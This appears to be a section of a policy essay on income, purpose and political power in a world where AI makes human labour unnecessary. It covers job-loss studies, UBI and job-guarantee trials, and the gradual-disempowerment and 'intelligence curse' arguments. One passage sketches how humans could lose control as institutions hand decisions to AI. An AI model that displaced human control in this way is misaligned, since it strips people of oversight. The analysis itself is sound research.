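Chan and colleagues attribute the change to the norm that able adults should have a job. Unemployment also does more harm in countries where that norm is stronger. Fryer's followers could instead attribute the change to the pension itself, which is usually safer than unemployment benefit and doesn't require proof of job applications. Two people with the same monthly income may feel very different if only one of them fears losing it. On either explanation, much of the misery of unemployment seems to come from rules and expectations that a society could change.

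If the norm is to blame, unemployment should hurt less where it is common. A British study did find that unemployed people felt less distressed if their partners, or others of the same sex in their region, were also out of work. Marienthal fits this view less well, since nearly everyone there was out of work and the village still sank into apathy, though its people were also poor and had grown up expecting to work at the mill. Shared joblessness may reduce the shame, but the Danish researchers also found that job loss raised death rates more where local unemployment was high.

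Some of what jobs give is also fairly easy to get elsewhere. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which older people who volunteered for as little as an hour a week had better health and a stronger sense of purpose, with little further gain beyond two hours. People who are already healthy and sociable are more likely to volunteer, so the true effect may be smaller. The benefit also seems to depend on feeling appreciated, which might be difficult for volunteers at a food bank if machines could run it better.

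### When appliances took over the housework

Housewives in the twentieth century had a similar experience. Their work was unpaid, so their experience shows what can happen when machines make people's labour less necessary without taking away a wage. Betsey Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, describes how washing machines and vacuum cleaners removed much of the heavy labour, but families then expected cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965 American mothers still spent 32 hours a week on housework. Many felt that the work no longer served much purpose, a complaint Betty Friedan described in *The Feminine Mystique* (1963).

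Large numbers of these women went on to take jobs, which seems to support Acemoglu. But Friedan also recommended education, public life and creative work, and earlier generations of women had found purpose in family and neighbourhood without a wage. A job was also the main route to independence from a husband, so the women who took one were not looking only for meaning. The episode suggests that people can stay busy and comfortable and still feel useless, and that new roles may take decades to appear.

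Stevenson doubts that higher incomes would replace what jobs give besides pay. People in rich countries report much higher life satisfaction than people in poor ones, but in a survey of 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Differences in religious belief accounted for that difference in meaning. In Japanese data, volunteering and taking part in the community mattered much more for a sense of purpose than income did.

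### Would people keep jobs they did not need?

In an American poll that Bharat Ramamurti published in December 2025, 67 per cent of respondents said that people need jobs to have purpose and dignity, according to Chan and colleagues. The question combined purpose with dignity and was about people in general, so respondents may have been thinking of how society treats the unemployed, or of what other people would do with their time. People answer quite differently when asked about their own jobs.

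Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. The survey asked the 7,106 who had jobs whether they would quit for a guaranteed income, starting at 60 per cent of their current salary and rising in steps of ten percentage points to 120 per cent, with benefits such as healthcare and pensions preserved. A slight majority said they would leave for 80 per cent of their salary, and about 75 per cent for all of it. But 20 per cent would stay even if offered 120 per cent. This share was highest in India, at nearly 29 per cent. The online sample there consisted largely of educated office workers.

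To interpret the answers, Jacobs writes the lowest payment a worker would accept as

T* = M + (N_W − N_NW) / α

Here M is the worker's salary, N_W is the non-monetary value of having the job, N_NW is the non-monetary value of life without it, and α converts those values into money. If the job is worth more to the worker than its pay, T* is higher than M. Counting those who refused every offer, the median worker's T* is only 80 per cent of salary. By this formula, that worker would be better off without the job, apart from the loss of pay. Jacobs stresses how attached people are to their work, and 81 per cent of his respondents were satisfied with their jobs, but evidently some satisfied workers would still prefer to be paid to leave.

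People who leave a job may still work, however, with or without pay. Jacobs also asked people what they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. Of those who mainly valued their job for its pay, 79 per cent chose some form of leisure. Among those who valued the work for its own sake, 57 per cent said they would volunteer or care for someone. Among those who valued status most, 55 per cent said they would look for other paid work or start a business. These answers were hypothetical, and a few months of free time might change some people's minds in either direction.

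Lottery winners have actually faced a choice of this kind, and they seem to contradict the survey. Chan and colleagues found that 85 to 89 per cent of winners in American and Swedish studies kept working. But a lottery winner keeps the prize whether she works or not, while Jacobs's respondents got the money only if they quit. Suppose a nurse earns £40,000 a year:

| What she is offered | Yearly income if she stays | Yearly income if she leaves |
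|---|---|---|
| A lottery prize worth £40,000 a year | £80,000 | £40,000 |
| Her full salary for quitting | £40,000 | £40,000 |
| 120% of her salary for quitting | £40,000 | £48,000 |

The prize winner doubles her income by staying at work. The nurse who turns down her full salary is in effect working for nothing, and the one who turns down 120 per cent is giving up £8,000 a year to keep her job. Unsurprisingly, far fewer people would do that. The difference in payment rules probably explains much of the gap between the two results, though nobody has measured how much.

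The lottery evidence still has some value. The average prize in the Swedish study was just under $400,000, which is too little for most people to retire on. In one American study the average was $7.2 million, and the winners who kept working had won $5.2 million on average. An ordinary wage adds little to that sum, so many of them must have had other reasons to stay, such as habit or the wish to seem unchanged. Winners did use their money to work less, and in Sweden many cut their hours or took a few weeks of unpaid leave.

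Lottery winners are the better guide to a work-optional world, where nobody would have to quit to receive an income. Judging by them, most people would keep working but take more time off, and Jacobs's results suggest that many would keep working partly for the extra money. In a redundant-labour world, they could not choose to keep their jobs. A nurse who wanted to stay on the ward would be more like someone forced to retire, except that her neighbours would have no jobs either.

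## Income and power when human labour is not needed

If nobody will pay a nurse a living wage, she needs another source of income. Even if she has one, she may still want to work. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) presents a model of how much she should work.

### When to stop working

In the simplest version, a person cares about two things, leisure and consumption above the subsistence level c0. If she works for a share ℓ of the time she could work, her satisfaction is

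U = u(c − c0) + v(1 − ℓ)

where c is her consumption. Both u and v rise more and more slowly, so an extra pound matters less to someone who already has plenty. She consumes everything she receives, which gives c = wℓ + T. Here w is her productivity, meaning what she would produce if she worked all the time she could, and T is income that she gets whether she works or not, such as dividends or a public payment. If w + T is less than c0, she cannot survive even by working flat out. If T alone is more than c0, she should stop working once her productivity is at or below

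w̄ = v′(1) / u′(T − c0)

The top of the fraction is what she loses by giving up the first moment of completely free time. The bottom is what a little more consumption is worth to her when she lives on T alone. A richer person gains less from extra consumption, so the threshold rises with T.

The numbers below are only an illustration, calculated with logarithms for both functions and with c0 = 10 and w = 40, in thousands of pounds a year. The best share of time to spend working is then ℓ = ½ − (T − c0)/(2w).

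| Income without working (T) | Best share of time spent working | Consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.375 | 35 |
| 30 | 0.25 | 40 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 |

Suppose T is 20 and machines reduce her productivity to zero. She loses the 15 she was earning but gets back all the time she spent working. With these functions, about 5.6 of extra income would make her as well off as before. Jacobs's survey likewise suggests that many workers would accept less than their lost wage.

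Korinek and Juelfs then imagine a planner who counts everyone's welfare equally and can assign work and income. The planner gives everyone the same consumption and asks the most productive people to work longest. As machines produce more, the least productive workers stop first, because society loses the least output without their work. Many welfare systems instead require people with poor job prospects to work for their benefits.

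So far work itself has been only a burden. The fuller model adds the non-monetary benefits of work, which economists call amenities. In the same illustration, suppose these add ln(1 + αℓ) to her satisfaction, where α measures how much of them she gets from her work. Even if her productivity is zero, she should spend a quarter of her time working if α = 2. If α is 1 or less, she should not work at all.

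People who choose freely in this way may still choose badly, for two reasons. Their work may benefit others, for example by creating social ties or political stability, and they may misjudge what it does for them. Someone who drifts through lonely days might be happier with a regular shift but turn it down. In simplified notation, the best subsidy for work is

s = (E + A − B) / u′(c)

where E is the benefit to others of a little more work, A is the true non-monetary benefit to the worker and B is the benefit she expects. The result can also be negative, which makes it a tax. That would apply to a man who believes his job is the key to his happiness but would be better off at home with his family. Korinek and Juelfs doubt that a society could agree on these values, and they suspect that in the long run it could find better ways than jobs to provide company and stability.

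### Useless work and a generous planner

The person with α = 2 keeps working at zero productivity because her amenities are assumed to depend only on her hours. That assumption is plausible for company and a structured day, but much less so for the sense of being useful. Most workers in Dur and Van Lent's data wanted a job that helps society. If a nurse learns that a machine would have done everything on her shift better, her α might drop from 2 to 0.5, and she would then be better off not working.

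She could keep her sense of purpose if patients still wanted a human. Korinek and Juelfs call such jobs nostalgic, and mention priests and judges as examples. These jobs survive only if customers can tell a person from a machine, prefer the person even when the machine has a better record, and have enough income to pay. There must also be enough of these jobs, because if millions of people compete for a few thousand posts, wages can fall below subsistence even though machines cannot fill those posts.

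A bigger problem is that the planner in the model shares out the income because the economists gave it that aim. Markets have no such planner, and in the United States the median family's wealth was worth only about two years of its income, according to Korinek and Juelfs. If wages disappeared and nobody redistributed anything, most families would soon be destitute in a very rich economy. The model therefore supports phasing out work only if people get the income first, and it does not explain why the owners of the machines would agree to that.

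### A basic income or a guaranteed job

If the government can afford it, a UBI is better in the model than payments that depend on work, because it raises T and lets people choose their own hours. Suppose instead that the government pays the same sum only to those who spend a quarter of their time in a public job that produces nothing of value. In the illustration, the person with α = 2 likes the job as much as a 12.5 per cent rise in her consumption above subsistence. For the person with α = 0.5, the job is as bad as losing about 16 per cent of that consumption. A job guarantee is formally voluntary, but someone with no other income has to accept the job.

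The advantage of a job guarantee is the workplace it provides. In the model, people can work whenever they like, but a firm has no reason to organise shifts, train staff or insure them if their work is worth nothing to it. A decent UBI with optional public jobs on top seems the best arrangement. Korinek and Juelfs come close to this. They would support jobs during the transition for people who want them, but reject conditions such as those in Susskind's conditional basic income, because these would let some people impose their idea of a useful life on others.

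Cost is the main obstacle to a universal basic income (UBI) today. In 2022, paying every American $1,000 a month would have used up almost all the federal government's revenue. Korinek and Juelfs would therefore start with a small UBI and increase it in line with income from sources other than labour, which would grow quickly if machines took over most production.

### What the trials found

In the largest of three recent trials, non-profit organisations in Texas and Illinois gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) found that the larger payment reduced labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. Recipients mostly used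 the time for leisure, and those with jobs did not find better ones. Recipients reported higher wellbeing than the comparison group in the first year, but not in the second or third.

Few people gave up work altogether. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, employment rose as the pandemic eased, from 58 to 72 per cent among recipients and from 59 to 74 per cent in the other group. The model predicts the extra leisure when T goes up, so it is a failure only if the payment was meant to get people into work. The fading wellbeing is more worrying for supporters of UBI, though these recipients knew the money would stop.

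DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project* gave 122 people in Germany €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, funded by about 140,000 private donors. Including the comparison group, it had almost 1,700 participants, whom Frankfurt School describes as working people aged 21 to 40 with modest incomes. CTV News' *A German experiment gave people a basic monthly income* reported that recipients worked 40 hours a week on average, the same as the comparison group, and were more likely to change jobs or enrol in further education. Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues found that recipients slept better, saw more of their friends and felt more in control of their lives. With so few recipients, the study could easily have missed a fall of an hour or so in the working week.

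In October 2020, the regional employment service began testing a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, the village Jahoda studied in the 1930s. It offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner evaluated the scheme in *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (2022). A lottery decided which of 62 participants would start first. Those who had started were better off financially than those still waiting, and reported more status, more social contact, a more structured day and a stronger sense of shared purpose. Their physical health did not change. Long-term unemployment in the municipality fell sharply.

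The Civilian Conservation Corps, which put unemployed young American men to work on conservation projects during the Great Depression, suggests that public jobs can have lasting effects. Chan and colleagues cite research which found that taking part lengthened the men's lives by about a year and raised their lifetime earnings by 4.6 per cent. Those higher earnings came from later employers, however, and there would be few of these in a world that did not need human labour.

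None of these trials comes close to testing a society without work. A nurse who knows that her payments will end in three years would be unwise to give up her career. Her neighbours still have jobs and may still expect her to have one. So few people receive the money that hospitals do not have to raise wages to keep their staff, and taxes do not rise because donors or an existing budget pay for the trials. In the model's terms, the trials raised T temporarily and did not change w, whereas redundancy means that w collapses permanently. The trials are most useful as evidence that most people keep working under a modest UBI in today's economy.

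### Libertarians and AI companies

Some of the best-known supporters of a basic income want a smaller state. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman proposed a negative income tax, under which people below a certain income receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. Unlike a basic income, the payment shrinks as earnings rise, but it shares the idea that poor people can spend money better than officials can spend it for them. Charles Murray went further in *In Our Hands* (2006), proposing to replace all existing benefits and state pensions with $10,000 a year for every American adult. He thought families and neighbours would take more responsibility for one another once the welfare agencies were gone.

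The philosopher Matt Zwolinski argued in *The Libertarian Case for a Basic Income* (2013) that unconditional cash would be less intrusive than the present welfare system, with its inspections and rules about how recipients live. He added that some of today's wealth comes from past theft and conquest, so even a strict defender of property rights might accept a payment as rough compensation.

The case against intrusive officials applies equally in a world without jobs. But replacing every other benefit with one flat payment would hurt people with expensive needs, such as a disabled man who requires constant care. Relatives with wages might have helped him manage, but without jobs they would have only the same flat payment. Libertarians would also have to accept much heavier taxes on owners than Friedman had in mind.

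Heads of AI companies have also made proposals. According to Mureithi's *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed that people own a share of the productivity AI generates, and Elon Musk has argued for a government-funded "Universal High Income". In a 2021 essay, Altman suggested that large companies give some of their shares to a public fund, which would pay every citizen a yearly sum. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that a large basic income might be a small part of the solution. In 2025 he told the news site Axios that governments might take perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue each time someone pays to use an AI model.

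These men have a stake in the subject. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million paid out in the American cash trial, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Mureithi warns that a guaranteed payment could win public acceptance for automation while a few companies keep the ownership and the profits. This objection applies more to Musk's plan than to Altman's fund, which would transfer some ownership. Shareholders have a legal claim on future profits, while people who live on a government payment depend on the next budget to renew it.

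### Why the powerful might stop paying

Two works from 2025 argue that such hopes are fragile. They are by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, and by Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*. Their shared argument goes roughly like this:

1. Governments need people to produce wealth, pay taxes and staff the army, the police and the civil service. Firms need them as workers and customers.
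2. People can withhold their work, their taxes or their obedience, so those in power have a reason to offer them schools, decent wages and political rights.
3. Once machines do the work, governments can live on taxes from AI companies. Educating a child or treating a sick worker no longer brings in revenue.
4. Machines also replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused a cruel order, and better surveillance makes protest easier to stop.
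5. People then depend on what the government chooses to give them, and they have little to bargain with if it decides to give less.

Even well-meaning governments could end up spending less on their people, because a country that spends heavily on people who produce nothing may fall behind a rival that spends the money on more computers. Drago and Laine expect a small number of owners and officials to end up with most of the power. Kulveit and colleagues think even those people could lose it, because firms and governments that let AI make their decisions would outcompete those that keep humans in control.

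Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have less and less influence over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy. The nurse's family might live comfortably under relative disempowerment for years and notice little wrong. A UBI would help pay for that comfort but also make the family more dependent on the state, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution only moves the problem from the economy to politics.

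The second step is weaker than it looks, because being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work and can act together. Rulers also needed the labour of slaves and serfs, who had almost no rights. Pensioners in democracies no longer work but have kept their pensions and their influence, partly because they vote. Their example suggests that political rights can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But most pensioners paid taxes for decades and have children who still do, and no country has yet been a democracy in which hardly anyone works.

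### What oil states show

The closest existing cases are rentier states, which get most of their revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing their citizens' work. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, drawing on the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

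Rulers who do not need their people's labour sometimes look after them anyway. *Position* (2026), which favours taxing AI use, overlooks this when it lists Oman and Saudi Arabia among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. But Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If AI made revolt hopeless, as Drago and Laine expect, future rulers would have less reason to build welfare states as Oman's did.

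The Gulf states also show what it is like to depend on a government that pays well. In 2001 most of them employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90 per cent. These jobs were secure, well paid and fairly light. Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries were happier than private ones, and that many young people in the Gulf preferred to stay unemployed until a government job came up. Foreign workers did much of the hard labour, which machines would do in a world that did not need human workers.

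After the price of oil fell in 2014, governments cut subsidies on necessities and often responded to objections with tighter limits on civic life and more repression. Citizens had enjoyed a good income for decades without gaining much say over it, which supports the fifth step of the argument. But most of these countries were autocracies before the oil money arrived, so that money cannot be the whole reason their citizens lack power.

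Norway is the best counterexample. It gets about 30 per cent of its state revenue from oil, and its public investment fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. It was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. They conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the danger, but they also want AI to be controlled by ordinary people and to keep those people useful.

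### Keeping a say without a job

The best reply to the argument from power is to give people other sources of leverage before their labour loses its value. If every adult owned shares in the companies that run the machines, they would have an income that did not depend on pleasing an official. But shares are only safe if courts enforce ownership, and a government with a loyal automated police force could confiscate them as easily as it could cancel a universal basic income. Shareholders therefore also need political protections, including elections that can remove a government and limits on who may command the machines.

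*Position* urges governments to tax AI companies while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens. The same reasoning applies to a public fund or a constitutional right to an income, because people may no longer have the leverage to win these measures once most of them have lost their jobs. This is a reason to act early, but it does not show that people must lose power when their labour is no longer needed. A rich democracy could support everyone with a small fraction of its output, and voters would have strong reasons to insist on it.

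Voters can insist on a basic income only in their own country. A nurse in Kenya has no vote in the United States or China, where most of the leading AI companies pay their taxes. Korinek and Juelfs point out that a truly universal basic income would have to include her, but there is no world government to raise the money. They suggest that the countries and companies that gain most could share their gains through aid and philanthropy. She would then depend on the goodwill of foreigners who did not need her labour and whom she could not remove from power.
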